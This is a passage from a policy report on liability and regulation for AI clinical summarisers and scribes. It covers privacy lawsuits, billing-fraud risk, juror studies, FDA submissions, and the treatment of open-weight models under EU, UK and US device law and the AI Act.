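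If Saucedo's allegation is true, the consent statements are hallucinations, and this is the closest case so far to one about a summarising error. The statements would also show how an error can harm the hospital, since they hid the lack of consent that the patient complains about. A reviewing clinician could easily have spotted the error, because the clinician knew whether anybody had asked for consent. But Saucedo alleges an injury to privacy, so the case may never test who is liable for a physical injury such as a bleed.

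TechTarget reports that patients filed a similar proposed class action over Abridge's scribe in federal court on 8 April 2026, against two other Californian health organisations, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. The vendor may not be a defendant in these cases. Alston Privacy analyses a recording suit that does not name Abridge as a defendant, although the complaint relies heavily on the company's handling of the audio.

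Privacy cases came first for financial reasons. According to ArcaMax, the Sharp suit cites a California provision for damages of $5,000 per violation. A patient who sues for an unlawful recording does not have to prove an injury, hire a medical expert or show what caused a bleed. If 10,000 patients had the same claim, damages would total $50 million.

A Washington judge has made one of the first American rulings on ambient AI recordings. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the judge considered exam-room audio administrative, like a doctor's handwritten notes. If other courts agree, a patient who thinks that a scribe invented something could lose access to the best proof. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's fight for the recording of a telehealth visit as a possible sign of future litigation.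 The patient in the anticoagulant case is in a better position, because the hospital record still exists and includes the later entry that stopped the drug. The model's draft might be missing, if the hospital did not keep it.

Some errors harm people but are not worth suing over. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found an invented claim of drug use in a medical letter. Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Patients can ask for such errors to be corrected under data protection law in Europe and Britain, or amended under American health privacy rules. Compensation would be hard to get unless the error led to bad treatment,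 a refused insurance policy or some other loss.

### Notes that raise the bill

An American hospital can also be liable to the government for a wrong summary. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, and the amount depends on the diagnoses that doctors document. Hospital coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from test results alone. In the earlier example, a summary that only lists creatinine values of 90, 130 and 180 would not change the payment, but one that interprets them as "acute kidney injury" might.

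A diagnosis suggested by the model may well be right and help the hospital bill for a condition it really treated, but somebody may also sign off, without noticing, a diagnosis that no doctor made or treated. The False Claims Act punishes anyone who submits a false claim to the federal government knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered.

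A single unnoticed error is therefore not fraud. The risk of liability for fraud grows if a hospital's own audit shows that the tool adds diagnoses and the hospital keeps billing for them. Audits are necessary for safety, but a hospital that ignores the results is in a worse legal position than it was before the audit.

The fee for most office and emergency visits now depends on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or, for office visits, on time spent. A longer note should not by itself raise the fee. However, a scribe can make a visit look more complex by listing problems the patient only mentioned in passing. Fox and colleagues found invented physical examinations in scribes' notes. These would rarely raise the fee under these rules, but they would make an investigator doubt the rest of the note.

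Prosecutors have had more success against software makers than patients have. The record-system company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million in 2017 to settle claims that it had misrepresented its software to get federal certification. Practice Fusion paid $145 million in 2020, partly over payments it took from an opioid maker for building alerts that encouraged prescribing. Neither case involved a language model, but a vendor might face similar claims if it advertised its scribe as a way to bill more without checking whether the extra diagnoses were true.

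### How jurors judge doctors who used AI

American malpractice cases can go before a jury, so several researchers have asked the public to judge imaginary doctors. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer surveyed 2,000 American adults for a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine*. Each participant read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system and a patient who was later harmed. Participants judged doctors more kindly for following AI advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get the same benefit.

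In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling the mock jurors how often the AI gave false alarms weakened the effect.

The second experiment suggests that if a hospital's AI checker flags the anticoagulant and the doctor signs anyway, a jury may be much less forgiving than if the tool had given no warning, though neither experiment is about summaries. This is fair when the warning is a good one, but less fair if the checker flags 20 harmless sentences for every dangerous one. A doctor's lawyer would want the jury to hear that figure.

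A doctor who signs a wrong draft without being warned of the error is in a similar position to the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Mock jurors who read about that radiologist were no harsher than those who read about one working without AI, so using a summariser may not by itself count against a doctor. These predictions are weak because the participants read short case descriptions alone, while real jurors hear experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

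### Providers and developers blame each other in advance

Vaidya reports that the provider groups that asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible argue mainly that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The American Hospital Association sent the agency its own recommendations on 19 October, according to AHA News (2026).

The argument is strong for tools that hospitals buy, because hospitals usually cannot change the prompt or the model themselves. It is weaker where the hospital caused the fault. For example, the maker may have explained which notes the tool needs, but the hospital still recorded stopped drugs in notes that the tool never reads.

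The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a more balanced position. In an issue brief described in Vaidya (2026), *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, it gives physicians, developers and health organisations separate responsibilities and argues that each should answer for its own part. Doctors would still bear some liability, which is notable because the AMA represents them. The brief does not settle who is liable in a case like the anticoagulant error, where the tool, the hospital's set-up and the signature may all have contributed.

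Developers have mostly responded by discussing oversight rather than compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the FDA to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when it judges how dangerous a wrong output could be. This would lower the risk rating of a tool whose drafts a doctor checks, so its maker would need less evidence. Provider groups, however, object to the responsibility that comes with checking the drafts.

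Device companies also resisted a general duty to monitor products in an earlier round of comments to the FDA. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association answered that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may need no monitoring after sale. This argument is weak when applied to summarisers, because a locked model can still do worse when a hospital changes how it writes notes.

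CTA, a trade group for technology companies, told the FDA that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative tools once they are in use. It asked for partnerships between the agency, developers and health organisations instead of burdensome mandates. Partnerships might improve monitoring, but unless the partners agree who is responsible, an injured patient has no clear party to sue.

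The FDA could not give provider groups everything they want. It can require a device maker to test and monitor a product, and a breach of those requirements would help a patient in court, but state courts and legislatures decide who pays damages. Its rules would also not cover any summariser that is not a device. RAPS reports that the American College of Radiology has told the agency that most medical AI products on the market fall outside device law. A hospital that wants the developer of such a product to be accountable needs a written agreement with a liability cap high enough to cover a serious injury. Few small hospitals have the leverage to demand those terms.

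## What the rules leave open for open-weight models

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has no vendor with whom it can try to negotiate over who pays for a wrong summary, as it could if it bought a tool. The model comes with a standard licence, which usually disclaims all liability. The hospital also has to do the work that a vendor would otherwise do, such as writing the prompt, connecting the model to the record system and testing the result. Device law and liability law mostly assume that some company made the tool and can answer for it, but with a downloaded model there may be no such company.

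### Why hospitals run their own copy

Hospitals most often choose open-weight models to keep patient records on their own computers. Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland could not send patient data to outside AI services, so Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested only models that the hospital could run itself. Running a model locally doesn't remove every risk, although *OpenMedEval*, a 2026 test of 172 open models on medical questions, presents local models as a complete answer to privacy concerns. The hospital still has to secure its own server, and a model that it trains further on patient records can sometimes reproduce parts of them. European law doesn't rule out hosted models, since the Dutch hospital uses one through Epic.

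Another reason is that a downloaded model doesn't change until the hospital replaces it, so test results stay valid for longer. The supplier of a hosted model can alter or withdraw it. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how NHS England used a summarisation tool to rehearse planned updates, such as a move from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6. With an open-weight model, a hospital could choose when, or whether, to make such a move, though the model would keep its faults until it was replaced.

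Cost is a weaker reason to choose an open-weight model than it looks. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a model that ran on a single consumer graphics card with no fee per query. But *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, a British study of scan reports, notes that most UK hospitals are unlikely to have even one such card. The hospital also needs staff who can run the system and fix it at night.

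The largest documented wave of deployments was in China. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the websites and WeChat accounts of the country's top 100 hospitals to identify 58 deployments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 48 hospitals. The first came less than four weeks after DeepSeek released the model, and 37 were in place a month later. At least 37 of the 58 ran privately. Half supported clinical documentation and 60% helped with diagnosis, so some must have done both.

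Only 36% of the announcements mentioned any assessment before deployment, and none explained how the hospital did it. Some hospitals may have tested carefully without saying so in a press notice. More than half of the announcements did not name the DeepSeek version. The rest named "R1", which is ambiguous because DeepSeek also released much smaller models under that name.

### How well the models summarise

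It is hard to say whether open-weight models summarise records as well as proprietary ones, because the models change faster than researchers can publish. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) compared five models on records from an American intensive care database. The proprietary models, especially Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote summaries closest to the doctors' own, while the open ones, Mistral and Llama 2, often hallucinated or repeated themselves. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the open models a hospital would download now.

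The Lausanne study is recent, but it tested small models and did not compare them with a proprietary model. Six models summarised 40 discharge letters in about 300 words each. The best scored 0.169 on a version of ROUGE, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words also scores badly, so a low score alone is weak evidence of a poor summary. However, clinicians who rated patient-friendly versions of discharge letters were mostly dissatisfied or neutral, and Xu and colleagues concluded that such models are currently inadequate for medical summarisation.

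Lausanne's hardware explains part of this. The team had three graphics cards with 72 GB of memory in total, so it excluded any model with more than 24 billion parameters. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. A hospital that can afford larger machines could probably do much better, so good local summaries are mainly an option for rich hospitals.

A medical label does not reliably indicate how well a model performs. One of the six models was a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 with extra medical training, and clinicians found hallucinations in 55% of its translations of discharge letters. It also ranked last on the automatic measure of translation quality, while the ordinary Phi-4 ranked first.

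The best recent result for open models is on a narrower task than summarising a hospital stay. The 2026 comparison on radiology reports found that a small open-weight model, after further training, matched a leading hosted model at extracting findings. Radiology reports are short and the items to extract are known in advance, whereas a discharge tool has to find, for example, the entry that stopped the anticoagulant in the record of a long stay. The result is encouraging, but a hospital would still have to test an open model's summaries on its own records.

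### Who counts as the manufacturer

The answer depends on how the model reaches the patient's record.

| Route | Manufacturer, if the tool is a device | If the tool is not a device |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor builds a product on the model | The vendor | Nobody in device law, but the vendor has ordinary legal duties |
| A hospital builds its own tool | The hospital, with exemptions in the EU and Britain | Nobody, though the hospital is responsible for its staff |
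| A clinician uses the bare model | Usually nobody, unless the hospital gave the model a medical purpose | Nobody |

A vendor that builds a device on another developer's model still has the manufacturer's duties. In *Large language models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA acknowledged that the device maker may not have the documentation that software standards call for, because the model's developer may hold it or may never have written it. The MHRA said such devices are difficult to bring into compliance but "not exempt". The FDA took a similar position in its August paper, which focuses on the finished device.

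The developer of an open-weight model is not normally a manufacturer, even if a fault lies in the model. It could become one by promoting the model for diagnosis. Judging by how the MHRA treats small print elsewhere, a licence term against medical use would not change that.

The bare model is the hardest case. Suppose a doctor runs a downloaded model on a hospital computer, pastes in the notes of the patient who bled, and asks for a discharge letter and advice about the anticoagulant. The developer gave the model no medical purpose, and the hospital never approved this use. According to MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), EU device law generally doesn't regulate how a professional uses a device, but a hospital that gives a research product a medical purpose has to follow the rules for in-house devices. The guidance doesn't mention language models,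 but by the same reasoning, a hospital that tells its doctors to use the model for diagnosis becomes responsible for it as a device. If a doctor uses it that way unprompted, nobody becomes a manufacturer.

A hospital that installs a general chat window and says nothing about diagnosis, knowing that doctors will ask about it, falls in between. The model may also produce such content without being asked. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), on a programme in which the regulator tries out rules with developers, found content outside the intended purpose in about 39% of real notes from the TORTUS scribe with its guardrails off, and in 20% with them on. A bare model has only the guardrails that its developer trained into it and any that the hospital adds.

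### In-house devices in the EU

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make a device for its own use without a CE mark or a notified body. MDCG gives software that a hospital develops and its professionals use on site as an example. Combining or modifying products to create a new device counts as manufacturing, so connecting a downloaded model to the record system would count if the result has a medical purpose. The hospital then has to meet several conditions:

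- It must not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It must have an appropriate quality management system and meet the MDR's relevant safety and performance requirements.
- It must document why no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of its patients, or do so well enough.
- It must publish a declaration about the device and give its national authority information on request.
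- It must review experience from clinical use and correct faults.

The condition about equivalent devices fits badly with hospitals' reasons for choosing open-weight models. MDCG defines the relevant needs as those of a group of patients who share a disease, condition or characteristic. Keeping records on site is a hospital need, and it's doubtful whether it counts as a patient need. Saving money doesn't count, because MDCG excludes devices that hospitals make purely for economic reasons.

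The hospital's best argument is that its own tool performs better than the certified products, for example by omitting fewer facts from stroke patients' records. Showing this takes a head-to-head test. If an equivalent certified product appears later, the hospital should start moving to it.

None of this applies to Version A, the plain draft, if the national authority decides that it is not a device. A vendor would need a notified body to assess Version C, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment, but a hospital could build the same tool without that assessment. The AI Act may not close this gap, because an in-house device does not go through the notified-body assessment that would make it high-risk. A hospital's own tool for suggesting anticoagulant doses could therefore face less outside scrutiny than an identical commercial one. National authorities can ask to see the paperwork and can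 restrict particular types of in-house device, but they need to know which hospitals to check.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would loosen these conditions. Hospitals could pass in-house devices to other institutions when this serves public health, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the proposal would also remove the condition about equivalent devices. Sharing would help small hospitals, because a university hospital could build a good summariser and give it to a 40-bed neighbour, but it would also spread any fault in the tool. For laboratory tests, a comparison by the Association for Laboratory Medicine shows that the receiving institution would have to report incidents to the one that supplied the device.

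### Hospital-built software in Britain and the United States

Britain has a similar exemption, but for software it rests on guidance, not law. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* explains that the 2002 regulations exempt only in vitro diagnostic devices, such as laboratory tests. But the MHRA tells hospitals to treat the exemption as covering all devices, because that has long been the practice. It intends to put this into law, but its list of subjects for the 2026 regulations does not include the exemption. A British hospital that builds Version C therefore relies on the MHRA choosing not to enforce the regulations against it.

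The exemption covers devices that a hospital makes and uses on its own premises or close by. A hospital can become a manufacturer by developing software or by giving a medical purpose to a product that has not been approved as a device. If it passes its tool to another legal entity, even for free, it loses the exemption and must meet the full requirements, as a company would. NHS trusts are separate legal entities, so this applies when one trust shares Version C with another.

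The MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines* ask for much the same as Article 5(5), including a search for commercial alternatives. They also ask hospitals to report incidents through the Yellow Card scheme, and to tell patients about the device and get their consent before using it. Getting consent would be awkward for a tool that runs on every discharge, though it makes sense for an implant. Hospitals in Northern Ireland can follow the EU guidance instead.

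American device law has no general exemption for hospitals. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice don't have to register with the FDA. Under the agency's policy on device software, a doctor who writes an app for their own patients is not a manufacturer, even if they share it within their group practice, but becomes one by promoting it to doctors elsewhere. Neither rule was written for a health system with thousands of users, so if Duke's Scout were a device, Duke would arguably be its manufacturer.

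The question may rarely arise, because a hospital can usually design a tool to fall under the exclusions for administrative software or decision support. The FDA also seems to have mostly left hospital-built software alone. In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the agency's attempt to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use. A hospital might make a similar argument about its software, although Congress has explicitly addressed software in device law.

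### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or have transparency duties such as marking AI-generated text. A university that publishes a plain summariser would therefore have few duties under the Act. If it supplied Version C as a medical device that needed assessment by a notified body, it would lose the exemption. A hospital that builds a private tool on an open model can't use the exemption either, because it has not released the tool under any licence.

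Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models who use an open licence and publish the weights, architecture and usage information don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

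Most of the documents that open developers can skip are ones whose absence the MHRA identified in 2023 as a problem for device makers, which is an odd result for medicine.

Anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. Further training can also make someone the provider of a new general-purpose model, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines only if it uses at least roughly a third of the computing power that went into the original. If that figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3 × 10^22.

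A hospital's training will fall far below the compute threshold. The graphics card in the British study performs at most about 3.6 × 10^13 operations a second, so a week of non-stop training uses about 2 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is about 1,500 times higher. In practice, a hospital's duties under the Act depend on the tool's purpose, and training a model on 10,000 old discharge letters does not by itself change them.

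The Act's high-risk duties for medical devices may never apply in their present form. Medical Device Network reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove these devices from the Act's high-risk scope.

### Free software and product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company sells a product that contains such software, the company is liable for defects in the free component, but whoever gave the software away is not. So if a vendor's discharge tool lists a stopped anticoagulant because a university's free model failed to include information from a later note, the patient can claim from the vendor. The vendor probably can't recover the money from the university, given the usual licence terms.

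Many open-weight models come from companies, and it is less clear when a company's free release of a model falls outside commercial activity. Under the Directive's recitals, software is commercial if the supplier charges a price or uses the customer's personal data for most purposes. The recitals don't cover companies that publish a model to attract customers to their paid services, but a court could reasonably call that commercial.

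The patient's position is worst when the hospital built the tool itself. The model's developer may be outside the Directive, and a public hospital can argue that treating patients is not a commercial activity. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, notes that under the MDR the use of a device in a hospital counts as commercial even without a profit motive. If courts applied that reading to the Directive, the hospital would be liable without proof of negligence. Otherwise, the patient would have to prove negligence, even though a patient at a hospital that bought an identical tool would not.

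### Duties that nobody has

Open weights let anyone run a model, but few developers publish the data they trained it on. The AI Act requires only a general summary of that data, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to produce one. This gap is less serious for tools that summarise health records, because a hospital can test their output directly. It matters most when a model is tested on publicly available records, which may have been in its training data.

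A more dangerous gap is that open licences don't normally oblige developers to warn anybody about faults they discover. If a developer finds that one version often overlooks phrases such as "no longer takes", it can correct the next version and say nothing about the old one. It also doesn't know who downloaded the model. A court might find that a company that knew of a danger should have published a warning, but this is untested for a free model. A vendor that built a medical device on the model has a legal duty to monitor the device, but a hospital that runs its own copy of the model has to watch for announcements itself.

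A manufacturer can withdraw its product and a hospital can switch off its own tool, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot delete copies on other people's machines. A doctor may still be running a copy on a laptop years later without the hospital knowing.

Reports of harm don't reliably reach the developer. MDCG leaves incident reporting for in-house devices to national law, and the MHRA asks for reports to be sent to it. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to EU officials, but hospitals have no duty to tell those developers about them. If all 48 Chinese hospitals found the same kind of error in their drug lists, each might treat it as a local problem.

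Licences for open-weight models differ in how much they restrict medical use. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and supplies the software "as is". Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, which should not affect a hospital's licensed doctors. Google states in its documentation for MedGemma, an open-weight medical model, that the outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. Terms like these help to keep the developer from becoming a manufacturer. They don't protect patients, because the developer will rarely find out that a hospital ignored them. They could also hurt the hospital in court, since a patient's lawyer can point out that the developer advised against the use. Restrictive terms can also disadvantage the developer, because a licence that limits use may not count as open source under EU law.

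Public registers and forms, including England's DTAC and the American model card, mostly rely on suppliers to fill them in. A hospital that builds Version A for itself has no supplier to list or device to declare, so its patients and their GPs may be unable to find out which model wrote the letter.

### A master file with nobody to keep it

The FDA has suggested a partial remedy for the missing information. Under its existing master file programme, a company can give the agency confidential details that other companies can refer to in their own applications. The August paper raises the idea of voluntary files for foundation models. Hall Render explains that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product is safe. Innolitics reports that the FDA sees "limited incentive to disclose" and is asking what would make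 the files useful.

The idea suits a company like OpenAI, which has secrets to protect and customers who want clearance. It is harder to apply when a vendor builds Version C on a model whose developer no longer maintains it or has closed down.

| What the file could contain | If nobody maintains the model |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Usually public already |
| Origin of the training data | Lost, unless the developer published it |
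| Medical test results, failures and results by patient group | Anyone with the weights can measure them |
| Safety guardrails | Testers can probe them, but can't learn how the developer trained them |
| Promises to announce updates | Nobody can give them, but the vendor's copy won't change |
| Audit logs | The vendor or hospital keeps its own |

Much of the file is either unnecessary for an open-weight model or something that outsiders could write. But the vendor could not supply the facts about training, and nobody would update the file when users discover faults later. Vendors also need the file holder's permission to refer to the file, which an absent developer cannot give.

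The FDA's suggestion covers platform providers as well as developers, so a cloud company that hosts an abandoned model might be able to file. A university or a group of hospitals could do the same work and publish it, since little about an open model is confidential. But either kind of file would help only with products that go through FDA review, which administrative summarisers do not.

### Lighter rules or stricter ones

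*Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* reports Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert's argument that open-source models offer the most viable route to approval as medical devices, because makers get more control over the architecture, the source of the training data, updates and the flow of patient data. A regulator could also keep the exact file that a maker tested and rerun the tests years later, which is impossible with a hosted model once its supplier has withdrawn it.

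The point about training data holds only if the developer has disclosed the data, and most do not. The rest is a persuasive case for making approval easier, but not for skipping it. A good test is more valuable when the model is fixed and open to inspection, but those properties don't show that anyone has done the test.

People who want stricter rules doubt that whoever adapts the model can do a manufacturer's job. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general abilities of adapted models conflict with the MDR's established approach to risk management. For example, a model that a hospital adapts for discharge letters will still answer questions about chemotherapy. The Chinese announcements somewhat support these doubts. Jiang and colleagues want existing regulation to cover downstream developers and users.

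Both sides could be right about different hospitals. Duke has the staff to test, monitor and repair a tool that it built. A hospital without a suitable graphics card probably lacks such staff too, so it would gain little from being allowed to inspect a model. An exemption that depends on evidence, as the one in Article 5(5) does on paper, accounts for this difference better than one that depends only on the hospital having made the tool.

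| Proposed remedy | Sponsor | What it would improve | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary master files for foundation models | FDA | Information about the model | Discussion only |
| Regulation of downstream developers and users | Jiang and colleagues | Testing before hospitals deploy a model | Academic recommendation |
| Governance in proportion to risk for products outside device law | MHRA | Accountability for tools such as Version A | Recommended in June 2026 |
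| A legal exemption, with conditions, for devices that hospitals make | MHRA | The weak legal basis in Britain | Intended |
| Transfer of in-house devices between institutions | European Commission | Access for small hospitals | In negotiation |
| A standard way for each hospital to test models on its own data | Xu and colleagues | Evidence about local performance | Published framework |

These proposals don't include a way for hospitals that run the same model to warn each other about faults. Such a system might be cheap to build. Every downloaded file has a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from its contents. A hospital that found a fault could publish the fingerprint with a description of the fault, and others could check whether they run the same file. Further training changes the fingerprint, so hospitals would also have to record which original model they started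 from.
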